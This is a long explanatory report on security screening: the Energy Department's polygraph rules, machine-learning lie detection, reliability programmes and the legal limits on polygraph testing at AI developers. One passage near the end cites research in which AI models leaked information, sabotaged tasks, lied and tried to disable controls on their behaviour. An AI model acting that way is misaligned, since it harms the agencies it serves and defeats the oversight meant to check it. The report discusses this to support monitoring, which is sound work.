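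The department kept random tests because the National Research Council committee thought they probably deter more than tests at fixed intervals. With random tests, an employee cannot plan to sell secrets just after one test and stop well before the next. But a small sample also lowers each employee's chance of being tested. If the department tests 5 percent of the pool each year, an employee has a 23 percent chance of facing at least one test in five years, compared with 100 percent under the old rule. McSlarrow wanted to keep the number of tests to a minimum, which spares loyal staff but also weakens deterrence.

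Random selection does not change the number of loyal people who fail for each spy caught, because the base rate stays the same. Tests that follow a foreign nexus issue should do better, if the file review picks out people who are more likely to be working for a foreign power.

Brad Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for more than thirty years, organised resistance to a plan for random polygraph and drug tests there, according to the undated *Los Alamos Scientist Organizes Resistance Against Polygraph Screening*, posted by a group that campaigns against the polygraph. He called polygraphy an insult to scientists and argued that anyone who agreed to a test cast doubt on their own standing as a scientist.

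### Refusing and failing under the 2006 rule

As before, employees may refuse the test or stop it, and stopping can count as a refusal. The department and its contractors must not give the job to an applicant who refuses a required test. If an employee refuses, the department or contractor must withdraw that person's access to the protected information and may also review their security clearance. The department must not record a federal employee's refusal in the personnel file. When the test concerns a specific incident, a refusal also goes to the security office for a clearance review unless the secretary decides otherwise.

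An employee who fails the test has more protection than one who refuses it. The department kept its old bans on punishing people for a test result alone and on substituting the result for another investigation. It also adopted McSlarrow's proposal to bar officials from recommending against access "solely on the basis of" a significant response or a no-opinion result. Because employees must lose access if they refuse the test but cannot lose it just for failing, they have a strong reason to take a test they distrust.

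The protection also depends heavily on the word "solely". Officials could combine a failed test with a minor fact, such as an unreported dinner with a foreign colleague, and decide against someone even if neither would justify that decision alone. The rule sets no minimum strength for the other evidence.

If an evaluation leaves significant foreign nexus questions open, the department may look into the person's finances, credit and travel, interview the person at length and arrange another polygraph. In 1999 it had called these checks, among others, too intrusive, but it now applies them only to people whose cases raise a question. The head of intelligence and counterintelligence may call a review board, which includes laboratory management if the person works for a contractor. The head then makes a written recommendation. The programme manager makes the decision, or the secretary does if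 the manager disagrees with the recommendation. An employee who loses access can ask for reconsideration.

The rule sets no deadline for any of this, although McSlarrow had complained of cases that nobody ever decided. Three commenters asked for an independent body to oversee the examinations. The department declined and relied instead on outside quality reviews of its examiners and on a pre-addressed envelope that each employee receives for comments and complaints.

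Employees who want a copy of their session's recording must request it under the freedom of information or privacy laws. If officials approve the person's access, they destroy everything except the examiner's report 90 days after the evaluation ends. This protects the employee's privacy, but it also means that if someone who passed later turns out to be a spy, nobody can go back to the charts to find out what the examiner missed.

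After the review that McSlarrow had ordered, officials decided that the interim clearance programme had enough other checks and kept using the polygraph in it. They removed the provision for this use from part 709 on the grounds that the programme concerned clearances, not counterintelligence.

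## Lie detection by software and artificial intelligence

Much of the uncertainty in a polygraph result comes from the examiner. Different examiners can read the same charts differently, as they did with Wen Ho Lee's, while a computer program gives the same chart the same score every time. Engineers have also built sensors that take readings without touching anyone, and trained software to look for lies in faces, voices and writing. But people show the same bodily signs for many reasons besides lying, and better equipment does not change that.

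### Scoring the charts by computer

A scoring program measures features of a chart, such as the rise in skin conductance after each question, and combines them into one number. Its developers set each feature's weight by fitting a statistical model to charts from people whose truthfulness they already know.

An appendix to the National Academies' 2003 report concentrated on two of these programs, the Computerized Polygraph System, based on research at the University of Utah, and PolyScore, developed at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The National Research Council committee thought that computers could potentially score charts better and more consistently than people. In its view, how much they could improve accuracy depended on whether it is proper to use other information the examiner has, such as a person's demographic group, history and behaviour. An examiner who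 uses this information may catch a liar whom the charts miss, or may just be acting on a prejudice. A program that includes demographic data could repeat the same prejudice across thousands of tests.

*Human and computer decision-making in PDD* (2012), an article in the journal *Polygraph*, reports how accurately a computer scored suspects' charts (PDD stands for the psychophysiological detection of deception). The computer found 26.5 percent of cases inconclusive. In the rest, it was right about 81.5 percent of truthful suspects and 87.9 percent of deceptive ones. If inconclusive results were equally common in both groups, it cleared about 60 percent of the truthful suspects, wrongly flagged about 14 percent as deceptive and left the rest undecided. The researchers had no examiners' scores for these cases, so this sample can't show whether the computer was more accurate than human examiners.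 Its accuracy is close to the 85 percent or so that the meta-analysis by Honts and colleagues implies for human examiners.

Automatic scoring would make an agency choose its threshold deliberately, because somebody has to enter a number. But it cannot fix a vague question, because such a question can make a truthful person uneasy, and the program will score that reaction like any other.

### Sensors that need no contact

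The National Research Council committee also considered alternatives to the polygraph's sensors. It found measurements of brain activity attractive in principle because they might reflect the mental processes involved in lying more directly than sweat or pulse do. But it knew of no technique more accurate than the polygraph.

In 2007 the Pentagon widened its polygraph programme to "credibility assessment", which covers existing and potential techniques for judging truthfulness from physiological reactions and behaviour (FAS, *DoD Adds "Credibility Assessment" to Polygraph Program*, 2007). The following year JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Defense Department, reviewed techniques that use lasers, radar, thermal cameras and eye trackers. The department withheld the panel's report until 2021. *Quest for Truth* (Aftergood, 2021) summarises the findings. The panel found that most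 of the techniques were unproven for detecting deception and that none was mature. It found no compelling evidence for monitoring people's physiology remotely in real operations, and no scientific evidence that anyone could infer future behaviour or intent.

JASON was harshest about voice stress analysis, which it called "useless". The panel wrote that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be far cheaper and could still persuade people that they faced a working lie detector, like the inert machine in a bogus pipeline interrogation.

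In a later review, *Alternate Technologies for the Detection of Deception*, Vendemia, Schillaci and colleagues (2013) were more hopeful about thermal imaging because preliminary studies suggested high accuracy. But preliminary results are a weak basis for buying equipment, since first evaluations tend to overestimate a test's accuracy.

The Pentagon expects contactless sensors to speed up assessments and to reduce inconsistencies in how examiners attach the equipment, according to Digital Trends. Combining several signals might also make the test harder to beat, because someone who can fake one signal may not manage to fake four. Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l'IA* describes the old trick of pressing on a tack hidden in a shoe to inflate reactions to the comparison questions.

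Measuring more signals does not reveal why a person reacted. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) describes the case of Emmanuel Mervilus, a New Jersey port worker whom police accused of robbery in 2006. He offered to take a polygraph test to prove his innocence, but his mother died in the days before it, and he failed. A jury convicted him, and an appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jurors. A thermal camera might have measured his distress more precisely than a blood pressure cuff, but it could not have shown whether grief or guilt caused it. According to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026), Sophie van der Zee, a researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, says that no sign of lying appears in everyone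 every time.

### The shortage of known liars

Machine learning could in theory find a pattern that human examiners have missed, perhaps a combination of small changes in breathing and skin temperature. To find it, developers need many recordings correctly labelled "lying" or "truthful". They can get these labels from three sources, all flawed.

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which volunteers lied because they instructed those volunteers to lie. But the volunteers are not spies and risk little, so a program trained on their data learns to recognize mild nervousness about a mock theft.

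Police files record people under real pressure, but many of the labels for who lied come from confessions. This creates the same bias as in the field studies of the polygraph, because a program trained on these files learns mainly from liars whom examiners could already catch.

Security agencies hold large archives of screening tests on employees, but nobody knows which of those employees lied. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at Northumbria University, raised this objection to the Pentagon's plans, according to Qubit. If developers use the examiners' verdicts as labels instead, the program learns to imitate the examiners. In the Energy Department's first 2,000 tests, for example, 85 people had significant responses, so a program that passed everybody would agree with the examiners 95.75 percent of the time and never catch a spy. Even 99 percent agreement would not show whether the examiners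 were right.

The National Research Council committee proposed mixing actors with false stories in with real job applicants. This would produce better labels, but the actors would still know they had nothing to lose.

### The Pentagon's Polygraph Next programme

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the US government, asked for $6.42 million in its fiscal 2027 budget for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* that the agency planned to spend between $5.65 million and $6.45 million in each later year up to 2031, bringing the total to $30.3 million. Digital Trends noted that the budget lists the programme's cost as continuing, so the final total could be higher. As of late September 2026, Congress had not approved the request.

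The agency wants contactless sensors, automated scoring that uses machine learning, and "decision aids" for examiners, to vet staff and detect insider threats. It also plans to store the data in the cloud and use them to refine the software. It has not said exactly which sensors it will use. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit picked Presage Technologies and Altec Research in 2023 to develop prototypes. Presage claims that it needs only an ordinary camera to read a person's pulse and breathing, while Altec's system follows head movement, the temperature of the face and the activity of its pores.

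In July 2026, an unnamed Pentagon official said the models were "primarily trained on data from laboratory-controlled studies using volunteer participants", according to a Defense News report that appeared in Military Times. For an early model meant to find deception in language, the Air Force had also used text from Twitter and Reddit and a vocabulary database called WordNet. Farakh Zaman of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research said the software learned slang and everyday vocabulary from these sources. He acknowledged that it needed more rigorous testing before anyone fielded a prototype.

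Slides that Defense News obtained through a records request show more ambitious plans. A diagram from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer questioning a clearance applicant while large language models (the technology behind chatbots) process the sound, video and transcript to gauge the applicant's emotions. Another slide lists a goal of 75 percent accuracy in interpreting an interviewee's feelings. Even if the software met that goal, it would only identify emotions such as fear or anger, and an honest applicant may also be afraid of the interview.

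In autumn 2026, after Defense News asked about these slides, DCSA said that its current research does not use generative AI or large language models, or analyse voices or facial expressions, but that it would continue to monitor such technologies for possible later use. It also said that the Air Force and the university that drew the diagram had no part in the current phase. The agency did not address the models that look for deceptive patterns in speech and writing. It called the project "Modernizing Polygraph", a name missing from its earlier statements, and declined to explain the project's scope. HigherGov, which summarises budget documents, describes another effort called "Reimagining Polygraph". Because so many names are in use, outsiders cannot be sure how much of the Pentagon's work DCSA's statement covers. The statement is compatible with the budget request, since software can use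 machine learning to score pulse and breathing without generating text or analysing voices.

DCSA has published no evidence that machine learning overcomes the polygraph's limits, according to Digital Trends. The American Polygraph Association claims that polygraphs are 80 to 94 percent accurate. That would not be accurate enough for the Defense Department's workforce, which Clubic puts at 2.8 million. If everyone took one test and 94 percent of truthful employees passed, about 168,000 truthful employees would fail.

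Decision aids could also bias the examiner. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents people in clearance disputes, pointed out that examiners now read the charts and form their own opinion, whereas the software would give them an opinion to start with. People tend to accept a computer's advice even when other information contradicts it, which is called automation bias. If all four of the Energy Department's evaluators had seen the same computer score first, their agreement would have been weaker evidence that they were right.

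### EyeDetect

EyeDetect, sold since 2014 by the Utah company Converus, replaces the examiner's questioning with questions on a screen. The person answers them for 30 to 40 minutes while infrared cameras record eye movements and pupil dilation, and software converts the measurements into a credibility score.

Steven Frazer, the company's chief executive, put EyeDetect's accuracy at 88 percent in an interview with Poulson (2026), in *U.S. State Department tapped special ops contractor to vet Haitian police*. That figure combines the results for liars and truthful people. Frazer was in Haiti, where the State Department was paying for EyeDetect tests of police recruits under a contract worth up to $2.3 million. He also said that a conventional polygraph is only 40 to 70 percent accurate, which is far below most published findings, but that the two tests together are 99 percent accurate.

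Poulson objected that the two tests would both be wrong 3.6 percent of the time (0.12 × 0.30), even if the higher polygraph figure was correct and the tests' errors were independent. The greater harm is to honest applicants. Frazer described EyeDetect as the top of a funnel with the polygraph at the end. If recruits have to pass both, and each test is as accurate for truthful people as he says, only about 62 percent of truthful recruits will get through (0.88 × 0.70). In medicine, a second test clears healthy people whom the first one flagged, but the second test in this funnel can only reject more truthful people. Frazer said the Haitian police could accept such errors because hundreds of people applied for every job, but "In the U.S., we don't have that luxury."

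There is less evidence from outside the company, and it is less favourable. The Defense Intelligence Agency had begun live trials of EyeDetect by 2022, and budget documents reported mixed results, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*. The Pentagon's polygraph school (the former Department of Defense Polygraph Institute) then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write its own algorithm for the eye data. Congress added $3 million for the work in fiscal 2023, and researchers from the University of Maryland and Texas A&M ran field trials of the test. DCSA expected to report the findings to decision-makers, but the only public description of the early results is that they were mixed. The rules for granting clearances do not authorise officials to use eye measurements as evidence.

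Converus ran its first field test in Colombia and did not publish the results. John Kircher, its chief scientist, said that the test seemed to work for well-educated people applying to an airline but was "ineffective" for less educated applicants to security companies. Kircher knew the problems of screening research well from running one of the small 1990 polygraph screening studies with Raskin, and he said that the Colombian data were limited. Buyers should still worry about this result most, because the test asked both groups about the same kind of conduct and seemed to work for only one of them.

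For *An Eye Scanning Lie Detector Is Forging a Dystopian Future*, the 2018 investigation that made the Colombian test public, WIRED also obtained records of how customers used EyeDetect. It concluded that people could bias the results, as they can with the polygraph. In the company's sales demonstration, which resembles the polygraph examiner's number trick, EyeDetect tries to identify which of eight numbers a visitor has secretly chosen. It succeeded with WIRED's reporter on the second attempt. A random guess would be right one time in eight, and recognising a number that somebody has just picked is much easier than judging the answer to a vague question about years of conduct.

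A company representative told The Intercept (2023) that critics misunderstand correlation, because nobody could tell liars from truthful people without some link between bodily changes and deception. That is true, and few critics deny it. Critics object that the link is too weak and variable for deciding whom to trust.

### Faces, voices and text

Other software uses only input from a camera, microphone or keyboard. In the European Union's iBorderCtrl project, travellers at home answered an animated character's questions over a webcam, according to Popular Science's *Here's how an AI lie detector can tell when you're fibbing*. A program called Silent Talker scored the video for deception. AVATAR, an American system with a virtual border guard, reached airport trials, according to HSToday's *AI Lie Detector Developed for Airport Security*. Both projects have since faded away. Spanish police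 have used a program called VeriPol to flag possibly false robbery reports based on patterns in the written statements.

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 analysis of more than 200 studies found that people are right about 54 percent of the time when judging whether someone is lying, according to Báo Mới's *Lầu Năm Góc phát triển dự án Polygraph+ 31 triệu USD*. Military Times reports that research has found AI analysis of speech, voices or faces to be about 50 percent accurate. An economist at the University of Würzburg trained an algorithm built on Google's language model BERT that detected lies in written statements more accurately than human judges, according to GZERO Media's *Tell me lies, tell me sweet little AIs*. But because people are right only slightly more than half the time, a program can be more accurate than they are and still be wrong very often.

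David Markowitz of Michigan State University tested a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini, on audio and video of mock interrogations of people accused of cheating in a trivia game. Gemini labelled more than 75 percent of them liars, according to Báo Mới, apparently because it treated being interrogated as a sign of wrongdoing. An employer that screened honest staff with such a model could end up investigating most of them. Markowitz also doubted claims that AI systems detect lies with 75 percent accuracy, because people are less accurate than that and the systems often reflect human judgment.

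High accuracy on the data used in development is little evidence that any of these tools will work on new cases. A text classifier trained on one subject may rely on words that liars happened to use about that subject, and a face model may rely on the lighting in one laboratory. Before buying such a tool, an employer should ask for results on people and topics that the developers had never used, with errors reported separately for liars and truthful people and inconclusive cases counted. Converus had results of that kind from Colombia but did not release them.

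## Background, lifestyle and reliability screening

Espionage is too rare, and spies hide it too well, for any known test to find it reliably. Agencies therefore look at how their employees live and work. Some intelligence agencies give lifestyle-scope polygraph tests, with questions about private conduct. Security offices investigate a person's background and then keep checking that person's records. The Energy Department runs a reliability programme in which supervisors and doctors monitor whether people who handle nuclear weapons and materials remain fit to do so.

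### Lifestyle tests and background checks

A lifestyle-scope polygraph, which officials call an expanded-scope or full-scope polygraph, works like the counterintelligence tests at the weapons laboratories but covers more topics. *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines it as covering all the counterintelligence topics plus criminal conduct, drug involvement and false answers on security forms. According to AFIO, an association of former intelligence officers, future employees of the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office must take a test of this kind. AFIO also lists financial problems and computer abuse as topics, and says agencies have dropped their questions about sexual orientation.

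Background investigators rely on documents and on what other people tell them. Agencies used to repeat the investigation every few years, so the security office might not learn of an arrest or a sudden debt until the next review. Under a scheme called Trusted Workforce 2.0, the US government now vets its cleared staff continuously and judges them against a common set of guidelines (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*).

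### The Human Reliability Program

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers far fewer people and watches them much more closely. Its rules are part 712 of title 10 of the federal regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), which the department has since amended. The programme covers people who:

- have access to, guard or transport the most strictly protected quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium;
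- work with, protect or transport nuclear explosives;
- know the weaknesses of the systems that protect such shipments;
- hold another post in which they could do unacceptable damage, if senior officials approve its inclusion.

Before nominating a post under the last heading, a manager must check whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make inclusion unnecessary, and must adopt those controls if practicable. This order is sensible because an employer that redesigns a job so that nobody can do great damage alone has less reason to examine the private life of whoever holds it.

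Everyone in the programme must be recertified at least every 12 months. Recertification depends on a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, an evaluation by the programme's management and a check of the person's security file.

Supervisors use their personal knowledge of an employee to judge whether the person is reliable. The regulation lists thirteen kinds of concern, including deceit, recurring financial irresponsibility, alcohol use disorders, hostility towards colleagues, unusual stress and depression. The last item is any unusual conduct that tends to show the person is unreliable, which leaves a lot to the supervisor's judgment. Employees must also report their own problems and any they notice in certified colleagues.

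Doctors and psychologists assess whether the person can do the particular job, but only after the employer has given them an analysis of the job's tasks. The psychologist interviews each employee every year and gives a written psychological test on entry and every third year. Only the programme's physicians may receive the psychologist's findings. Employees must immediately report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment, and must see the medical staff before returning from five or more days of sick leave.

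**Drug and alcohol tests** come without warning at least once a year, and employees have two hours to appear. An employee who refuses a drug test, or whose test shows illegal drug use, must stop the sensitive work at once. An employee with a breath alcohol reading of 0.02 percent or more must go home and stay off those duties for 24 hours. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before scheduled work. Nobody in the programme may have used a hallucinogen in the previous five years.

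If a supervisor reasonably believes that an employee has become unreliable, the supervisor must immediately take the person off sensitive duties, bar them from areas that hold nuclear material and tell the programme's management within 24 hours. Temporary removal is a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, and does not by itself justify cutting their pay. Officials may then reinstate the employee, require treatment or further assessment, or begin to revoke the certification. Someone who completes an approved drug or alcohol rehabilitation programme can return, with unannounced follow-up tests for three years.

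An employee who loses certification can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and bring a lawyer and witnesses, but is unlikely to win. The employee must show that the decision was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge must resolve any doubt against the employee, and may not consider evidence that the person has recovered since the decision.

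Certified employees in some positions must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation under the department's 2006 polygraph rule. Under that rule, people cannot lose their access solely because they failed a polygraph test, but under part 712 any doubt counts against them.

In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) published a rule under which many of its regulations, including part 712, would expire unless the secretary extended them. The department gave most of them one year but gave part 712 five, because the programme it governs protects staff, facilities and nuclear materials. The rule was to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless it drew significant adverse comments.

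### What the findings can predict

When an agency uses a lifestyle test to keep out future spies, the examiner infers from the charts that an applicant lied about taking drugs, and the agency infers from the drug use that the applicant might betray secrets. The polygraph's errors weaken the first inference, and hardly anything supports the second. The National Research Council committee found no explicit statement of a plausible theory linking past conduct, such as drug use, to a different kind of conduct later, such as revealing classified information. Lying on a security form is perhaps more telling than the drug use itself, because the applicant has deceived the employer, but people also lie about drugs simply because they want the job.

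Background investigators have firmer facts, but they have the same difficulty predicting anything from them. A debt might tempt someone to spy, but it usually doesn't. An unexplained deposit is better evidence because it may be payment for past spying, as it was with Aldrich Ames.

The Human Reliability Program has an easier task because it looks mainly for impairment, which is much more common than espionage and can often be measured directly. A guard who is drunk at a plutonium store is dangerous that day, whatever his loyalties, and a breath test can establish that he is drunk. Doctors can also follow up a worrying result with better tests, which polygraph examiners cannot do. A strict threshold is therefore easier to defend, especially when the first consequence is paid time away from sensitive work. However, the program's annual psychological interview is not a way to find spies.

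### What convicted spies had in common

The best public source on American spies is a database kept by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center. The Pentagon set up the centre in 1986 after discovering that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had betrayed secrets for 20 years. Its first report, by Wood and Wiskoff (1992), *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, covered 117 people. The total had reached 209 by the time of Herbig (2017), *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, which grouped them by when they began spying or related offences:

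| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money was a motive | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Aged 40 or older at the start | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| No security clearance at the start | 18% | 28% | 43% |

In the most recent group, money was still the most common motive, followed by divided loyalties at 22 percent. Disgruntlement nearly tied with ingratiation, the wish to please somebody, for third place.

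Half of the recent spies began at 40 or later, so a check on a young recruit may come decades too early. Sixty-eight percent of the recent spies received no payment, so a search for unexplained wealth would miss most of them. Clearance checks do not cover people without clearances, who accounted for 62 of the spies across all three periods. Of these, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets, and 10 relied on what they remembered from earlier access. An employer that screens only its current staff will miss former employees who still remember secrets.

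The evidence on debts and drinking is harder to use. Herbig drew on newspapers, court papers, biographies and similar sources, and recorded personal troubles and official security concerns where information was available. But journalists investigate the debts and drinking of convicted spies, and nobody publishes the same facts about their colleagues. Even an accurate count of spies who drank heavily would be of little use without a similar count for loyal employees.

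Knowing an employee's sex, for example, barely helps identify a spy. Men made up 91 percent of the recent spies, but Herbig also reported that men held government and military jobs with access to secrets four times as often as women, so about 80 percent of the people in those jobs were men. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, learning that an employee is a man raises the chance that he is a spy only to about 1.1 in 1,000.

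Screening for traits that are much more common among spies has the same base-rate problem as the polygraph. If 30 percent of spies and 10 percent of loyal employees had serious debts, a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies would have three spies and 999 loyal employees in debt. A security officer might look instead for people with three signs, such as debts, heavy drinking and a grievance, each occurring at those same rates. If the signs were unrelated, only about ten loyal employees would show all three. But fewer than 3 percent of spies would show all three, so the officer would probably find none of the ten. In practice, debts and drinking often go together, so the combination would tell the officer even less.

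### Foreign ties and foreign birth

Foreign ties deserve attention because a spy usually needs someone to pass information to. An unreported relationship with a foreign official is a specific fact that an investigator can pursue, while birth in another country is a much weaker reason for concern because a great many loyal colleagues were also born abroad.

Secrecy News summarised Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) as finding that more spies were acting from divided loyalties, but 65 percent of American spies were still native-born. Suppose that ten of 10,000 employees are spies, that the other 35 percent of spies are foreign-born, and that one in five employees is too. Three or four of the spies would then be among the 2,000 foreign-born employees, about 99.8 percent of whom would be loyal. Officials who concentrated on this group would also overlook the other six or seven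 spies.

The count may reflect suspicion, because the database contains only spies who were caught. If investigators watch foreign-born staff more closely, they will catch a larger share of the foreign-born spies, and the resulting figures will seem to justify the extra attention. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Nowrasteh, of the Cato Institute, argued that the benefits of any government action against espionage should outweigh its costs. For a laboratory that recruits worldwide, those costs include losing scientists who leave, or never apply, because they expect to be under suspicion.

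Agencies once asked about sexual orientation in polygraph tests, which is a reason to be wary of how such lists of risky traits are drawn up. Of the 173 spies whose orientation Herbig could classify, seven were gay.

### Records, treatment and colleagues

The strongest argument for these methods is that other people can check the findings. An employee can dispute an error in a bank statement or a court record much more easily than a polygraph chart. A reliability programme can also help the person it flags. An employee who is drinking too much may get treatment and return to work, which is better for the employer than dismissing a skilled person or missing the problem.

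Background checks can miss dangerous employees. Aaron Alexis, who worked for a defence contractor, had passed repeated background investigations before he shot 12 people dead at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, according to Herbig. In the month before the attack, he had consulted medical and security staff about his mental health complaints. Under a programme like the Energy Department's, one official should receive such information and be able to suspend access quickly, but Alexis or somebody else would still have had to report it.

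Colleagues notice things that aren't in any record. Colleagues reported both Ames and Ana Montes years before their arrests, but security officers did not investigate the reports fully. Since colleagues also report people who are merely odd or unpopular, an employer has to investigate each report properly before acting on it.

Supporters of lifestyle tests could cite Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba for 30 years with his wife, Gwendolyn. Before he obtained his clearance, the couple had grown marijuana in their basement and made illegal trips to Cuba. A lifestyle test might have revealed the marijuana, but many loyal Americans had grown it too. The trips were the better clue, and an examiner could have asked about foreign contacts in a counterintelligence-scope test without asking about drugs.

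### Concealment and privacy

All of these methods give people a reason to hide their problems. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, had to disclose his contacts with foreigners, but he reported his lover, a Chinese graduate student to whom he passed classified information, under a masculine version of her name. When Montes travelled to Cuba for training in 1985, Cuban agents gave her false passports for the later stages of the journey, so her own passport would not have shown where she went.

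Honest people may also conceal an illness. An employee in the Human Reliability Program who becomes depressed may avoid seeing a doctor, because he must report the condition if it requires treatment and knows that officials will resolve any doubt against him. The programme would then have discouraged treatment in the person it most needs to help. The rules reduce this deterrent by allowing people to return after treatment and by not making temporary removal a reason to cut pay. They also encourage early disclosure, since a judge will not consider a recovery that comes after revocation. These incentives are hard to evaluate because the programme has no record of illnesses that people successfully hide. An anonymous survey asking staff whether they had avoided treatment for fear of losing certification would give a rough idea.

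Participants also lose considerable privacy. They sign releases and waivers for medical examinations and drug tests, and supervisors assess their moods and finances. Most people would probably accept this for someone who transports warheads, but it is much harder to justify for an office worker whose access an employer could limit with a password and a second signature.

### Software that watches employees

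Automated monitoring could replace some of this scrutiny with a record of what people do at work. Federal agencies already have a policy of monitoring user activity on all classified networks, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Monitoring suits conduct that leaves a clear trace. Software could have raised an alarm when Wen Ho Lee copied weapons codes, without anyone asking about his character or travels.

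Computer monitoring works much less well against other spies. Kendall Myers often memorised documents at work or took notes, and Gwendolyn typed them up at home. A program monitoring his computer would have recorded an analyst reading material he had permission to read.

Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, examined the use of AI to watch for insider threats at nuclear facilities. They saw possible advantages in software that works around the clock, finds patterns across several systems and applies the same criteria to everyone. But they noted that insiders adapt and that data on them are scarce. They warned that the software could disrupt work, be misused, give attackers new openings, and harm privacy and fairness.

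The scarcity of data is as serious an obstacle here as in automated lie detection. Two hundred and nine spies over almost seven decades, many of whom worked with paper, are too few and too varied to train a program on. A program that learns from past investigations may also pick up a bias against foreign-born staff. Adding polygraph results would not solve this. The National Research Council committee expected that systems combining polygraph results with other data would share the problems of computerised chart scoring, and might multiply them.

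Constant monitoring can also produce many false alarms, even with a low error rate. Suppose a program checks 10,000 loyal employees on each of 250 working days and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them each day. It would raise ten false alarms a day, or 2,500 a year, and investigators would soon stop reading them carefully. If the errors were independent, about 22 percent of the staff would be flagged at least once within a year.

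A program that reads everyone's messages and files also has more access than most of the people it watches. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue that agencies should treat AI models with such access as potential insiders. In experiments, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks, lied and tried to switch off controls on their behavior. The researchers caution that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. They recommend testing each model in the setting where an agency will use it, monitoring it continuously and limiting the damage it could do if the monitoring fails.

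## Whether AI developers should use polygraph screening

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids private companies in the United States from screening their staff by polygraph, however dangerous their technology is. The Energy Department could test weapons scientists only because the Act exempts the federal government. An AI developer's staff could therefore face screening only if the government did the testing or Congress changed the law. Either way, screening a whole workforce would be a bad idea because of the polygraph's error rates. The argument for testing a few people with exceptional access, or suspects after a theft, is better, but a company has stronger tools in both situations.

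### What the law forbids

The federal *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* prohibits private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test. They also may not use, accept or ask about the results of one, or dismiss, discipline or refuse to hire anyone for declining a test, failing one or complaining about a violation. A company cannot avoid the ban by making the test voluntary, because the request itself is unlawful. It also cannot rely on consent in an employment contract, because employees can waive their rights under the act only in a signed settlement of a complaint or lawsuit.

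The Act's definition of a lie detector includes polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion on whether someone is honest. An eye-tracking test such as EyeDetect almost certainly fits that description. It is less clear whether a program that searches employees' messages for signs of lying counts as a "device", so a company that bought one would be taking a legal risk.

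Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $10,000. Adjusted for inflation, it is now $26,262 for any violation, according to the eCFR's *Civil money penalties*. The Department of Labor (2026) left its penalties unchanged this year. If a company asked 2,000 employees to take a test and the department charged the maximum for each, the total would be about $52.5 million. A large AI developer could afford that, but lawsuits might worry it more. Employees have three years to sue, can sue on behalf of colleagues in the same position, and can win reinstatement, promotion and lost pay. The department can also ask a court to stop the testing.

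### When a test is lawful

The Act does not apply to federal, state or local government employers. It also lets the federal government test some employees of private companies if the test is part of a counterintelligence function. These include employees of any Defense Department contractor, and the wording does not limit this to those who work on the defence contract, whereas the exemption for FBI contractors covers only people who work under the contract. Pistillo and colleagues report that the Pentagon now runs AI models on its classified networks. On a plain reading of the Act, government examiners could test the staff of a developer that supplies those models under contract, although a court might read the exemption more narrowly.

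A separate exemption covers consultants to any federal agency, and the consultants' employees, if their duties involve top secret information or a Special Access Program. In all these cases the government gives the test, and the company cannot give one itself. The exemptions mention only giving the test, so the ban on asking about results may still apply to the company.

A private employer may request a polygraph test itself while it is investigating a specific loss, such as theft, industrial espionage or sabotage. It must meet several conditions, most of them listed in the U.S. Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*:

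- the investigation is under way and concerns economic loss or injury to the business;
- the employee had access to the property under investigation, a condition quoted by FindLaw;
- the employer reasonably suspects that the employee was involved;
- the employer gives the employee a signed statement beforehand, describing the incident and the reasons for testing that person.

This exemption requires both access and suspicion, so a company probably cannot test everyone who could have opened a stolen file. It also covers only polygraphs, which the Act defines as instruments that continuously record at least breathing, cardiovascular activity and skin conductance. A company investigating a theft therefore could not use EyeDetect or software that analyses faces.

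The employee must receive written notice, may consult a lawyer before each phase of the test and must see every relevant question in writing before the recording starts. The employer may not punish the employee for failing or refusing the test without additional supporting evidence. This protection is limited, because the evidence of access and suspicion that justified the test can count as the additional evidence, as can anything the employee says during the test.

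### State and European law

The federal Act leaves stricter state laws and union agreements in force, except where the federal government does the testing. California, home to several leading AI companies, bars private employers from requiring a lie detector test as a condition of employment, even after a theft. Massachusetts forbids employers even to request one. A company with offices in several states would need to check the law in each before testing a suspect.

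Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban clearly covers software that looks for fear in an employee's face or voice. It is doubtful that a vendor could avoid the ban by arguing that its program infers deception, which is not an emotion, or that catching spies is a safety reason, especially if the program works by recognising signs of fear. The ban would not cover a polygraph scored by hand, which is not an AI system, but national employment and privacy laws might.

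### What researchers propose for AI staff

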